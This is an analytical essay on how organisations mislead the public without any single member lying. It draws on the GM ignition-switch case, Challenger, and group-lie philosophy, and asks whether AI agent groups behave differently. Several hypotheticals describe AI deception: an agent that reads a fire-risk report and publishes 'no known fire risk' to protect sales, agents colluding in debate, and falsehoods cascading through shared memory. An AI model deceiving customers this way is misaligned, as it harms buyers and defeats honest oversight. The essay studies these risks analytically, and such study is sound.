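# Differences between human employees and AI agents in organisational deception

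## How a company can deceive when no employee lies

Organisational deception occurs when a company, agency or other body that acts through many people misleads customers, regulators or the public. Often someone inside knows the truth and lies about it, but an organisation can also mislead outsiders without anyone lying, because the facts that would show its statement to be false are held by different people who never put them together. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies have begun to arrange these agents in groups that divide up work much as office staff do. Whether such groups are more or less prone than human staff to mislead the public in this way depends on what makes such deception possible among people.

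At a hypothetical small company that makes electric heaters, a test engineer finds that the thermostat sticks in about one heater in two hundred after a year's use, and that a heater with a stuck thermostat can scorch a carpet. She files a test report. The monthly summary for management allows one line per component, so she enters "thermostat: some wear, under review", which is true. A colleague in marketing uses the summary to write the website's safety page, which says that the heater has no known fire risk. A director checks that the page agrees with the summary and approves it. The claim on the website is false and the company's own files contain the evidence against it, but the engineer never saw the web page and the other two never saw the test report.

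This is diffused deception, in which an organisation misleads outsiders although no single member both knows the truth and makes or approves the false statement. It would be a conspiracy if several people knew about the thermostat and agreed to hide it. If the marketing writer had read the test report and written his sentence anyway, it would be an ordinary lie by one employee. If nobody had ever run a year-long test of the thermostat, the company would have made an honest error, because nobody there would have known the truth.

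The border with honest error is not sharp. In the heater company a single document would have settled the matter. Elsewhere it takes two or three facts and an inference that nobody has drawn, and the harder the inference, the less it means to call the truth something the company already had. There is a second soft edge. Suppose the engineer later reads the website, sees the mistake and keeps quiet because her manager dislikes bad news. She neither wrote nor approved the sentence, so the case still falls under the definition, though she is no longer innocent. (Philosophers disagree about whether the company itself lies in such a case, and lawyers about whether a court may add up what its employees separately knew.)

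### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because the ignition switch turned too easily. The weight of other keys on the ring could move it from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and cut the power assistance to the steering and brakes. The front airbags could also fail to inflate in a crash, and GM took a long time to connect this failure with the switch. A dozen years, more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths passed before the recall, according to *GM inquiry into defective ignition switch draws fire* (Los Angeles Times, 2014). A year later, *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (IndustryWeek, 2015) put the confirmed deaths at 124.

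GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He presented his findings in Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, and summarised them for a Senate committee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents, so the factual record is unusually full. However, the report is not a neutral source. Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM (Insurance Journal, 2014), and he concluded that the top executives had known few details. Prosecutors and critics later disagreed with parts of his account.

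In 2002, one engineer approved the ignition switch although it fell far below GM's own specification for torque, the force needed to turn it. According to Valukas, the people who investigated the Cobalt did not learn of this approval until 2013. In 2004 and 2005 they knew from complaints by drivers and journalists that the cars stalled, but they did not know that the airbags would fail once the key had slipped to Accessory. That failure resulted from how GM had built its own cars, and Valukas told the Senate that he found it amazing that the engineers on the case had not understood it. Information about the weak switch, the stalls and the airbags was all available inside GM, but only someone who put it together could see the danger.

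GM's engineers classified the stalls caused by the faulty ignition switch as a nuisance to customers, not a safety matter, because they reasoned that a driver whose engine had died could still, with effort, steer the car to the side of the road. *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014) quotes Valukas's description of how GM saw the fault, as "annoying but not particularly problematic". Because of this classification, the problem went to committees that asked whether each proposed repair was worth the money, which would not have been the question for a safety matter. GM turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

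In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators later noticed that the accident data for cars before and after model year 2008 differed sharply, but they could not explain why, because as far as they could tell every car had the same switch. In 2009 a safety engineer asked the engineer who had approved both switches whether the switch had changed. Fortune (2014) reports that he said there had been no change that would affect the shut-off problem, and quotes Valukas's remark on the unchanged part number: "Had others known, the recall would have happened sooner." Unlike at the heater company, where everybody told the truth as far as they knew it, one person at GM gave a false answer. But he gave it to a colleague, and it kept the facts divided among different employees for several more years.

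Valukas reports that in February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice saying that the low torque could let the key slip and that the car might stall. GM asked dealers to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, but did not send the notice to customers. In June 2005 GM publicly acknowledged the fault and gave an assurance that it posed no safety concern. Of everything in the case, this assurance most resembles the heater company's web page. It was false, but it matched what the responsible engineers believed, and on Valukas's account those engineers did not know the fact about the airbags.

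The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received many reports from GM but learned little from them. Carmakers must report death and injury claims to NHTSA with a code for the component involved, but no code existed for the ignition switch. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, pointed out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) that GM had filed 2,004 such reports on the recalled models by the end of 2013, though not all were necessarily about the switch. GM had coded one death that the Center links to the switch as "Unknown" and another, in which a stalled Saturn Ion left a mother and daughter in rising water, as "Engine and Engine Cooling". The Center thinks Valukas should have given these filings far more weight.

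Employees also avoided leaving traces. A number of them told the investigators that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any (Valukas's report, quoted in Atlanta Black Star, *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*). The investigators never found a written ban; employees had passed the rule on to one another over the years. Another witness described the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing outward at somebody else (Valukas's report, quoted in GM Authority, 2014). So many committees considered the switch that Valukas could not establish who, if anyone, had made the decisions.

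People outside GM had linked the airbag failures to the switch by 2007, the year GM's own staff began to notice that airbags were not inflating. GM's staff could have found the link in the company's databases, but they did not search them properly. In 2011 outside lawyers warned GM that a court might award punitive damages for the years of inaction. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer made the decisive discovery by taking apart an old switch and a new one and comparing them. GM still took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

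By the spring of 2012, the deception was no longer diffused. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015), the staff investigating the airbags, along with certain supervisors and company lawyers, knew by then that the switch could disable airbags in at least some Cobalts. The law required disclosure within five working days, but they told neither NHTSA nor the public for about 20 months. They kept the inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, and GM staff twice gave the regulator presentations that prosecutors call incomplete and therefore misleading. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers, and it paid $900 million. A year earlier, its press release on Valukas's findings, *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014), had said that he found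 no conspiracy or cover-up, a description that is hard to defend for the years after 2012.

Yet even in the last phase, some people at GM may have spread a falsehood in good faith. Into the spring of 2013, GM's dealers sold used cars with the bad switch, along with certificates from GM that the ignition system met all safety standards. Whoever issued those certificates may have known nothing about the investigation, and could have believed what they certified because others at GM were hiding the truth.

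The earlier phase is open to dispute too. The Center for Auto Safety calls Valukas's report a whitewash. It argues that GM must have known that stalling is a safety defect even if the airbags work, because a federal court had ruled against the company on this point in 1976 and stalling had been the subject of more than 300 recalls. If the relevant managers remembered this in 2005, the June assurance looks much more like an ordinary lie. But GM's engineers may never have heard of a judgment that its lawyers had received almost thirty years before. That would be diffused deception with the pieces spread over time as well as over departments. The evidence does not settle which reading is right for every person involved, but it does support the conclusion that for several years at least some of the people responsible for the problem were missing a fact that others had.

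### Structural secrecy and four human conditions

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the structure of organisations, and of their relations with regulators, makes it harder to know and understand what goes on in the workplace (*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, 1998). This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Departments, ranks and distance separate people from one another's work, specialists write in language that colleagues elsewhere cannot follow, and summaries leave things out. Rules that require everyone to circulate more information can make matters worse, because the paper piles up and people stop reading it.

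NASA had tried to guard against this by having reviewers from outside the engineering teams formally challenge the teams' risk assessments before each launch. But the shuttle had 60 million components, and the reviewers depended on briefings from the people whose work they were checking, so they could challenge only what those people showed them. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers plotted the damage to the booster rockets on all earlier flights against the temperature at launch, and the chart showed a clear link with cold weather. The engineers who argued on the eve of the launch about whether it was too cold to fly had the same data, but none of them had drawn that chart. Vaughan also found that the managers whom the official inquiry accused of breaking reporting rules had followed them.

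Challenger was more a fatal misjudgement than a deception of the public, and Vaughan explains how people come to accept a risk. Her account still fits the GM case closely, and together they suggest four conditions under which a human organisation can mislead even though nobody in it lies.

The most basic reason a company can deceive when no employee lies is that people have separate minds with separate information. As Vaughan puts it, each employee may act legitimately in a chain of actions by others whom he never sees, and the chain as a whole may still break the law. GM's in-house lawyers, for example, saw the crash claims as they came in, but ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, explained in their defence that their committees' main job was to value claims and forecast settlements. Only some of the lawyers thought they were also supposed to look out for safety trends.

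Records are the next condition, and they failed at GM in two ways. Staff never created some of them, such as notes of the safety meetings and a new part number, and nobody consulted many of those that did exist. Investigators collected 41 million documents from GM, so the company had no general shortage of records. Better record-keeping alone would not have made staff use the databases they already had.

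Fear and career interest also keep people silent, though the two cases offer weaker evidence for this condition than for the other three, and none of it quite shows fear of dismissal. The GM salute and the belief about lawyers and notes both point towards it. On the night before the Challenger launch, some participants in the conference call had information that might have changed the outcome but did not speak. Vaughan attributes this partly to deference to authority. Others thought they had not worked on the boosters recently enough to have a say. Only one of the contractor's engineers expected a catastrophe, and he said nothing because by NASA's norms it was not his place.

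Vaughan's review of the research found little support for the idea that fear of sanctions (penalties meant to deter misconduct, such as fines, dismissal or loss of credit) restrains managers from deceiving. Lawmakers rely heavily on this idea because managers have salaries and reputations to lose. In one set of seventeen case studies of misconduct by public bodies, only two contained signs that anyone had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. Another researcher interviewed managers and concluded that they mostly do not think in terms of deterrence. Sanctions also cannot deter a person who does not realise that he is contributing to a false statement.

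Finally, the processes were slow. GM's committees debated repairs for months, and its investigation of the airbags dragged on for years. The assurance of June 2005 therefore went uncorrected for more than eight years while people kept driving the cars. But the slowness also gave everyone many chances to ask more questions, and gave an outside expert time to take the switches apart.

### The same work done by AI agents

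Explaining how AI agents might differ on these four points requires a few terms. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response, using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Training also gives a model dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as mentioning a doubt or leaving it out. A company that uses a model usually runs many copies at once. Each copy is an instance, with its own instructions and context, which is the text the instance can draw on as it works. A transcript is the stored record of an instance's inputs, outputs, actions and, where the company keeps it, written reasoning. Shared memory is a store that several agents can write to and search while they work. An AI organisation is a group of agents with different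 roles that communicate and work towards a common goal.

Now suppose that three instances of one model do the jobs at the heater company. The first has the test report in its context. The second has the one-line summary and writes the safety page. The third receives the page and the summary and approves the page. All three have identical weights, so they share the same dispositions and everything the model learned in training. But the second cannot see the test report unless a person or a program passes it on or places it in a shared memory that the second then searches.

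Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, proposes that a group of AI agents is partly analogous to a human staff. Agents divide work, hand over partial results and fall into routines, as people do, but these patterns depend on instructions, memory, stored traces and permissions rather than on an employment relation, trust or professional identity. An operator can also copy, reset and monitor agents with few social consequences. Liu lists characteristic failures: agents lose context when one hands work to another, treat compressed summaries as authoritative, and make the same mistakes as each other. The failure with summaries is what went wrong with the heater. Liu draws on theory, simulated tasks and a set of recorded agent runs, and offers these as evidence of mechanisms, not of how often such failures happen in real companies.

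AI agents differ from human employees on each of the four conditions. Human colleagues have separate minds and separate information, whereas agents can share the same weights, and a shared memory can give them all access to what one of them has read. People forget, lose papers and decline to take notes, while the operator of an AI organisation can keep a complete transcript of every instance and search them all by machine. An agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose, so it lacks an employee's usual reasons for keeping quiet and can't be punished in the usual ways. Agents also work very fast, so a false statement or its correction might pass from test report to website in minutes. It is too early to assume that any of these differences makes diffused deception rarer or more common.

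"More likely" can mean that any given statement by an AI organisation has a higher chance of being misleading, or that such organisations put out more misleading statements in total. As a hypothetical example, if a human company publishes 1,000 statements a year and 1 per cent of them mislead in the diffused way, it puts out 10 misleading statements. An AI organisation that publishes 100,000 statements with a rate of 0.1 per cent puts out 100, even though each of its statements is a tenth as likely to mislead. A buyer who reads a single safety page will care mainly about the rate, but a regulator who has to find and correct the misleading statements will also care about the total.

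## Conceptual arguments: what an organisation of AI agents knows and when it lies

Whether the heater company lied on its safety page depends on whether a company can believe something, and whether one engineer's knowledge counts as the company's belief. Philosophers who study group belief and judges who try companies have each worked out answers for human organisations, but some of those answers change when the organisation is made up of AI agents.

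### When a group lies

A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false, and many philosophers add that the person must intend to deceive. They define a group lie in the same way, by what the group asserts, believes and intends. The intention requirement is contested. For example, a firm may keep denying a fraud after a court has seen proof of it, only because an admission would expose the firm to further claims. The firm does not expect anyone to believe the denial, but most people would still call it a lie.

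It is easier to tell whether a group has asserted something, because a group can speak through anyone who has the authority to speak for it. In her 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey concludes that a group can lie even when no member lies. According to Dunn's review of the book, which has the same title, she reasons that people can authorise someone else to speak for them but not to believe for them. The heater company authorised its marketing writer to speak for it, so the company asserted that the heater had no known fire risk. An AI agent that publishes the page with its operator's permission speaks for the operator in the same way.

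It is harder to say what a group believes. The simplest account is that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. Only the engineer believed that the heater could scorch a carpet, so on this account the company did not believe it and made an honest error. But knowledge in a company is nearly always specialised, so the account would excuse almost every company that keeps its specialists apart from its spokespeople.

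Margaret Gilbert and others hold instead that a group believes what its members have jointly accepted as the group's view. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, gives the example of a board that settles on Maggie as the best candidate for a job although each director privately ranks her second or third. Only the "operative members", those with a say on the question, count, so the staff of an Apple shop do not decide what Apple believes. At the heater company, the director accepted the claim on the web page, so the company believed it. On this account, diffused deception can hardly ever be a group lie, because the people in charge have accepted the false statement in good faith.

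Lackey objects that the joint acceptance account clears groups of lying even when every member knows the truth. In her example, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and causes disease. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept, as the company's official position, that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company advertises accordingly. If joint acceptance is enough for group belief, the company believes its advertisements and is not lying. Dunn thinks the objection succeeds because the account makes group belief too voluntary.

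Schwengerer replies that the tobacco company does something wrong but does not lie. If the scientific studies are part of the company's own evidence, the company has failed to adjust its belief to its evidence, as everyone may expect a believer to do. If only the individual directors have the studies, and the board has jointly accepted that no reliable studies exist, the company lacks evidence that it ought to have. He compares this to a physicist who protects a pet theory by avoiding any lecture that might refute it. In both cases, Schwengerer calls the fault an intentional epistemic mistake, a blameworthy failure in how the company forms its beliefs.

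It is hard to accept that the tobacco company made a mistake about evidence, because every director knows the truth and votes for the falsehood in order to sell cigarettes. If that is a mistake about evidence, few corporate falsehoods would count as lies. But the reply fits diffused deception much better than the tobacco case it was meant for. The heater company was negligent in the ordinary sense, because it should have considered the test report when it made a claim about fire, partly because customers expect a manufacturer to know whether its products are safe and partly because the report was easy to get.

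Lackey's own account falls between counting how many members believe something and asking what they jointly accept. It holds that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their reasons, taken together, do not contradict one another. The answer therefore depends on which members count as operative. The heater company believed there was a risk if its operative members are the engineers who test thermostats, but not if they are the people who approve safety claims.

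Another account, which Lackey rejects and Dunn partly defends, allows a group to believe a conclusion that nobody in it has drawn. On this premise-based account, a group believes each premise that enough of its operative members believe, and whatever follows from those premises. In Dunn's example, three workers will give up some pay for new safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Suppose each worker accepts two of the three premises and rejects a different one. Each premise then has a two-to-one majority, so the group believes that the sacrifice is warranted although none of the workers does. If the specialists in each department count as the operative members for their own premise, General Motors may have believed that its switch could disable the airbags before any engineer had worked it out. It seems strange to call that a belief, but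 the case shows how far a theory can go in attributing to an organisation a truth that none of its members has recognised.

In *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, Hormio (2022) argues that an honest statement by an organisation with expertise requires "narrative coherence". The statement must not conflict with what the group has said before, what it knows or what its relevant subgroups believe, unless the group can give a coherent reason for the change. Hormio also requires "narrative intention", which means that the group formed its position in good faith on the best evidence it could feasibly get.

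For Hormio, group knowledge includes "operating knowledge", which only the members who need it have, or which is in files they can open. It counts as long as it is tied to the right roles and lines of communication. For example, if three members of a choir of fifty know the provisional dates of the autumn concerts, the choir knows them too, even if its leaders have heard only that a schedule exists. Her main case is an invented oil company whose scientists confirm climate change in an internal report to the board. The directors sincerely think that climate science is a hoax and advertise that it is unreliable. Hormio calls the advertisement a group lie because the scientists are the operative members on what the science shows.

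By this standard, the heater company had operating knowledge, because testing thermostats was the engineer's job, she filed her report, and the director could see that the thermostat was "under review". The page therefore fails narrative coherence. It probably fails narrative intention too, since Hormio says it is not enough to rely on whatever evidence somebody happens to bring to a meeting. However, she offers her constraint as a test of honesty, not a definition of lying. In her examples, someone receives the group's knowledge and sets it aside, which nobody at the heater company did. She separates lies from honest mistakes by the size of the gap between what the group knew and what it said, and by how often the group repeats the claim. By that test, the page begins as a mistake and gets closer to a lie the longer the company prints it.

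*On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) discusses a case that is even closer to diffused deception. A journalist asks a drug company's spokeswoman whether its slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. She does not know and has no time to ask, so she gives her best guess, that it is. Most of the board know from confidential tests that it is not. On Lackey's account, the company has unknowingly asserted something it does not believe. Whether it lied depends on its intention, and on any account that bases a group's intentions on those of its members, it did not intend to deceive, because the board members had not heard the question.

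Hyska then adds an executive who has deliberately kept the spokeswoman uninformed so that nobody could accuse the company of intending to deceive. Most people would now want to call the statement a lie, but the directors' intentions haven't changed. To get the verdict she wants, Lackey would need an account on which a group can intend something that few of its members are aware of. Functionalist accounts allow this because they identify an intention by its role in a system, which is to turn what the system believes and wants into what it does. But Hyska argues that Lackey cannot easily adopt one, because nobody can intend something on another's behalf, just as nobody can believe something on another's behalf.

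The scheming executive could keep a spokesperson ignorant more easily if the spokesperson were an AI agent. He cannot stop a human spokeswoman from hearing rumours over lunch, but the operator of an AI organisation chooses what goes into each instance's context. One line in a configuration file can keep the test results from the agent that answers journalists. However, that line also records a decision. If a person wrote it to keep the agent ignorant, that person is a deceiver and can be blamed, whatever one thinks about whether groups have beliefs.

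### One believer or many

Saying that an AI agent believes something raises the question of whether it has a mind. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this question by treating belief as an engineering term for a commitment that is based on evidence and guides what the agent does next. In this sense, an agent that reads the test report and then refuses to write "no known fire risk" believes that there is a risk.

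Such a belief can come from the weights, which all copies share, or from one instance's own context. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that groups of language models are distinctive because the models combine extensive knowledge from training with the ability to adapt to what they encounter in context.

The dispute over group belief hardly matters for knowledge stored in the weights that all copies of a model share. If one copy has learned that soya can cause severe allergic reactions, all of them have, so both a majority and the operative members believe it, without any need for a vote. An AI organisation that published the opposite could not defend itself by saying that the facts were scattered among its members, though the copy that wrote the statement might still have failed to use something it had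 learned. In human companies, members share little knowledge in this way beyond common sense.

Diffused deception, however, usually depends on facts about particular events. Suppose a bakery runs on three instances of one model. The purchasing instance reads a notice that a supplier will now make an emulsifier from soya instead of sunflower. The recipe instance has a recipe showing that the bakery's oat biscuit contains this emulsifier. The labelling instance has last year's list of ingredients, which mentions only sunflower, and it puts "soya-free" on ten thousand packets. All three learned in training that soya is an allergen and that emulsifiers can be made from it. Any one of them would probably object to the label if it had both the notice and the recipe in its context. But the weights they share contained only the general facts about soya, and the notice and the recipe were in separate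 contexts.

An operator can bring the facts together by passing messages between the instances or by giving them a shared memory. This does not require shared weights, because two different models could use the same memory. Shared weights help an instance understand the facts once it has them. Vaughan's specialists could not follow one another's language, but the bakery's purchasing instance has the same training in food labelling as the labelling instance, so it is better placed than a human buyer to see why the supplier's notice matters.

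Shared weights could also create false confidence. The labelling instance might reason that a copy of itself in purchasing would have reported any new allergen, and treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing had changed. That inference is sound only if copies of the model reliably report such things. If the model tends to keep to its assigned task, the purchasing instance shares that tendency and would not have reported a new allergen even if there was one.

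Researchers have begun to treat whether a group of AI agents is one agent or many as something to test. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) sets out a framework for determining when language-model agents, each with its own prompt, context and objectives, act as if they were a single agent pursuing a coherent goal. One application is to agents that are supposed to argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, but which may collude. The result depends on how the agents behave together and cannot be inferred from their identical weights alone. A group can also act as one agent without its members sharing every fact, as well-drilled human teams do. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) measures how information spreads beyond the agent that first had it and whether the group retains or loses it. The bakery is one believer about soya in general but several about its own biscuits,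 with the number on a given day depending on what its instances have passed on.

### Whether an unread log counts as knowledge

If an operator keeps every transcript, its records contain the supplier's notice, the recipe and the label, even though no instance has seen all three. One could argue that the organisation therefore knew. The best-known argument that a mind can include written records is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). In its example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address. In the passage that Philosophy Now's *The Notebook* quotes, Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

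They do not claim this for every piece of paper a person owns. The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes the four features of the notebook that matter to them: Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he endorsed it in the past.

An unread log does not meet the condition of regular use, since nobody consults it before acting. Its accessibility varies. A machine can search a million transcripts quickly, but someone still has to think of the right question, and permissions may keep one department's agents out of another's files. Automatic endorsement would be unwise, because a complete log contains drafts that an agent rejected, guesses that turned out to be wrong and falsehoods that outsiders typed in. The log also fails the condition of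 past endorsement, because the recorder stores every sentence whether or not an agent judged it to be true. On these conditions, a company with an unread log has evidence but not knowledge. Some philosophers doubt that belief requires past endorsement, but even without that condition an unread log does not count as memory.

A shared memory can do much better if agents write down only what they have checked and the system searches the memory before it publishes anything. It then resembles Otto's notebook on all four points. Li and colleagues propose a similar system, which stores the agents' beliefs in a separate structure and passes each proposed change through a "Cognitive Firewall" that limits or rejects changes with little evidence behind them. They also discuss how groups of agents can go wrong together, for example through manufactured consensus or falsehoods that cascade from one agent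 to the next. Automatically endorsing what is in memory helps it count as knowledge, but also exposes agents to these failures, because one bad entry can reach all of them.

Hormio's standard for files is looser than Clark and Chalmers's, since she requires only that the relevant members can access them and that the files belong to someone's role. She would probably count the log as group knowledge if some agent had the job of searching it, even on a day when the agent failed to do so. Clark and Chalmers want to know what guides Otto's behaviour, which an unread log can't do, whereas Hormio wants to know what an organisation may honestly say. An organisation that has appointed a reader can't disown what the reader was supposed to find. Her standard seems better for judging a misleading statement. Awkwardly, though, it implies that an operator who never appoints a reader knows less and has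 fewer lies to answer for, so her requirement of good faith has to cover that case.

### When courts add up what employees know

American courts have faced the same problem with banks. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew cash from one branch of the Bank of New England 31 times by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more. The law required the bank to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000, but it filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another a second part and another a third, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank.

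The bank argued on appeal that this would convict a company for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. Bownes (1987) upheld the instruction for the federal appeals court in *United States v. Bank of New England*. He reasoned that companies routinely divide up knowledge, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Under this reasoning, known as the collective knowledge doctrine, the heater company would count as having known of the fire risk when it published the page.

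The judgment strongly supports adding up employees' knowledge, but it gives no support for adding up their intentions. The bank also had to have broken the law wilfully, and the court did not allow the jury to find wilfulness merely by adding innocent employees together. The prosecution had to show that some employee had acted wilfully or that the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The jury could judge such indifference from how the bank had informed its staff of the law and checked that they obeyed it. The bank was also not a clear case of divided knowledge, because a teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was a good customer. An internal memo had also explained the rule on multiple transactions to the branch managers and head tellers. The jury acquitted McDonough and the two head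 tellers who stood trial, so only the company was convicted.

Judges in securities fraud cases have been more reluctant to combine what different employees knew. These cases require "scienter", a guilty state of mind, and plaintiffs have tried to establish a company's scienter from what several people separately knew and said. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2008), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this approach in *Southland v. Inspire* (2004) and held that a company has scienter only if an individual has it. The worry is that combining one person's statement with other people's knowledge could make a company liable for fraud that no individual committed. This could happen if a chief executive praised a drug in good faith while two scientists in a distant laboratory kept quiet about a bad result.

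Other courts were more willing, at least at the start of a lawsuit. In 2008, several appeals courts used a theory of collective scienter to let cases against companies go forward (Holland & Knight, 2009). *Makor Issues & Right v. Tellabs Incorporated*, one of the rulings in this line, explains that the complaint must still support a strong inference of scienter by itself, because Congress apparently did not want weak complaints to put companies to the expense of discovery, the stage at which they hand over internal documents. Even a perfect set of transcripts is therefore of little use to an investor who cannot see it until the complaint has met this standard.

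Both lines of cases concern what employees know, which leaves a gap when AI agents do the work. On a literal reading of the Bank of New England judgment, a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know, so if agents did all the work, that sum could be nothing. In NYU's *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, Diamantis warns that automation will shield companies from most civil and criminal liability if the law keeps equating a company's misconduct with that of its staff. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he proposes treating the algorithms a company relies on as parts of its mind, much as Otto's notebook is part of his. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows, which auditors and courts could use.

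If courts extended the collective knowledge doctrine to agents, it would be far more powerful than it was against the bank. Prosecutors had to reconstruct what the tellers knew from testimony and memos, whereas a transcript shows what was in each instance's context at each moment. Almost any fact that any agent had read would count as the company's knowledge, so a large AI organisation would "know" a vast number of things that no agent or person had ever connected. Knowledge would then be so easy to prove that it would no longer distinguish guilty companies from innocent ones. The argument would shift to whether the operator had been indifferent, which would depend on whether it had built a way to connect related facts and checked that it worked.

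### Intention without a personal stake

An AI agent's lack of a salary or career to protect does not show that it cannot intend to deceive. A volunteer who lies to protect a charity's reputation intends his audience to believe something false, and gaining nothing himself affects only his motive. Suppose an agent with the goal of selling heaters has in its context a test report showing a fire risk, writes in its reasoning that the report would put customers off, and then publishes "no known fire risk". On a functionalist account, the agent intends to deceive, since its goal and what it has read lead it to choose a false statement because that statement will mislead customers.

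Someone who thinks that intention requires consciousness, or requires that something matter to the agent itself, will disagree. On that view no AI agent intends to deceive, so an organisation made up only of AI agents could not lie under any definition of lying that requires intent. Lackey's tobacco example is a good reason to be wary of this result, because she designed it to show how a theory of group belief can excuse an organisation too easily. The people who set the agent's goal may share the blame or carry most of it, but the statement can still count as a lie.

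In diffused deception, the agent that writes the false sentence does not know the truth, so it cannot intend to hide it, whatever it has to gain. It may, however, write the sentence without any evidence, because safety pages commonly contain one like it. Philosophers call this bullshit. Hormio follows Lackey in distinguishing it from lying, since the speaker has no view on whether the claim is true and makes it only to serve a purpose. An organisation that lets an agent publish safety claims this way is at least negligent.

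### How the AI features change classification and frequency

Complete records have the largest effect on how a case is classified. If the heater company had no practical way of finding the test report, it made an honest error. If a few seconds' search would have found the report but nobody set one up, the company was negligent, and a court that combines what different parts of a company know might find that it knew. If the system put the report into the writing agent's context and the agent made the claim anyway, the company lied, and the deception is no longer diffused. The customer reads the same false page in all three cases, and records make such pages less common only if a person or system checks them before publication.

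Shared weights seldom affect whether a statement counts as a lie, because the facts at issue are rarely ones that the model learned in training. They can affect how often the organisation lies, because every copy has the same habit of passing on doubts or leaving them out. On a functionalist view, a lie told without a personal stake is still a lie, but having no stake may remove a reason for an agent to stay silent when it notices a colleague's mistake. Experiments are needed to establish the size, and even the direction, of each effect.

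Speed affects how often misleading statements appear, but it cannot by itself turn a mistake into a lie. Hormio treats repetition as a sign of lying. This test makes sense for people, because somebody has another chance to object each time a company reprints a claim. But an AI organisation can copy one unexamined sentence to ten thousand product pages in a minute, so anyone applying the test to it would have to count how many times an agent or a person reconsidered the claim, rather than the number of copies.

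## Experiments on shared weights: how alike copies of one model behave

Suppose the heater company gives its safety page to ten copies of one model and asks each whether the page is accurate. The copies share the same dispositions, so if training has made the model reliably honest, all ten may object to a false claim, whereas a human team of ten might include several people willing to let it through. Developers aim for such honesty, and Anthropic, for example, writes that it wants its model Claude to hold high standards of honesty. But if the model has a blind spot, such as a habit of accepting a summary without asking what it leaves out, all ten may approve the page, and their agreement will look far more reassuring than it should.

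Both predictions can be true of the same model, on different statements. How much a company gains from the nine extra reviewers depends on how often a single copy catches a false statement and how often the copies miss the same ones.

### How often copies are wrong together

Error correlation measures how far agents fail on the same cases. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured it for four small open models. The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, which focuses on common misconceptions. Error correlation averaged 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, and 0.40 between runs of different models.

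A standard formula from survey statistics turns such a correlation into an effective number of independent agents, where n is the actual number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten agents count as ten independent forecasters when their correlation is 0 and as one when it is 1. For ten copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.68, the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, so averaging their answers removes about as much error as averaging those of 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents with the cross-model correlation of 0.40 count as about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.5 for copies.

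The same study tested this in a simulated prediction market, where agents bet on answers and the price reflects the group's view. Ten copies of Llama each started with $100, saw the current price before each trade and traded for three rounds per question. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but ten copies were clearly not much better than one. Accuracy also stayed flat as the researchers increased the number of copies from 5 to 40.

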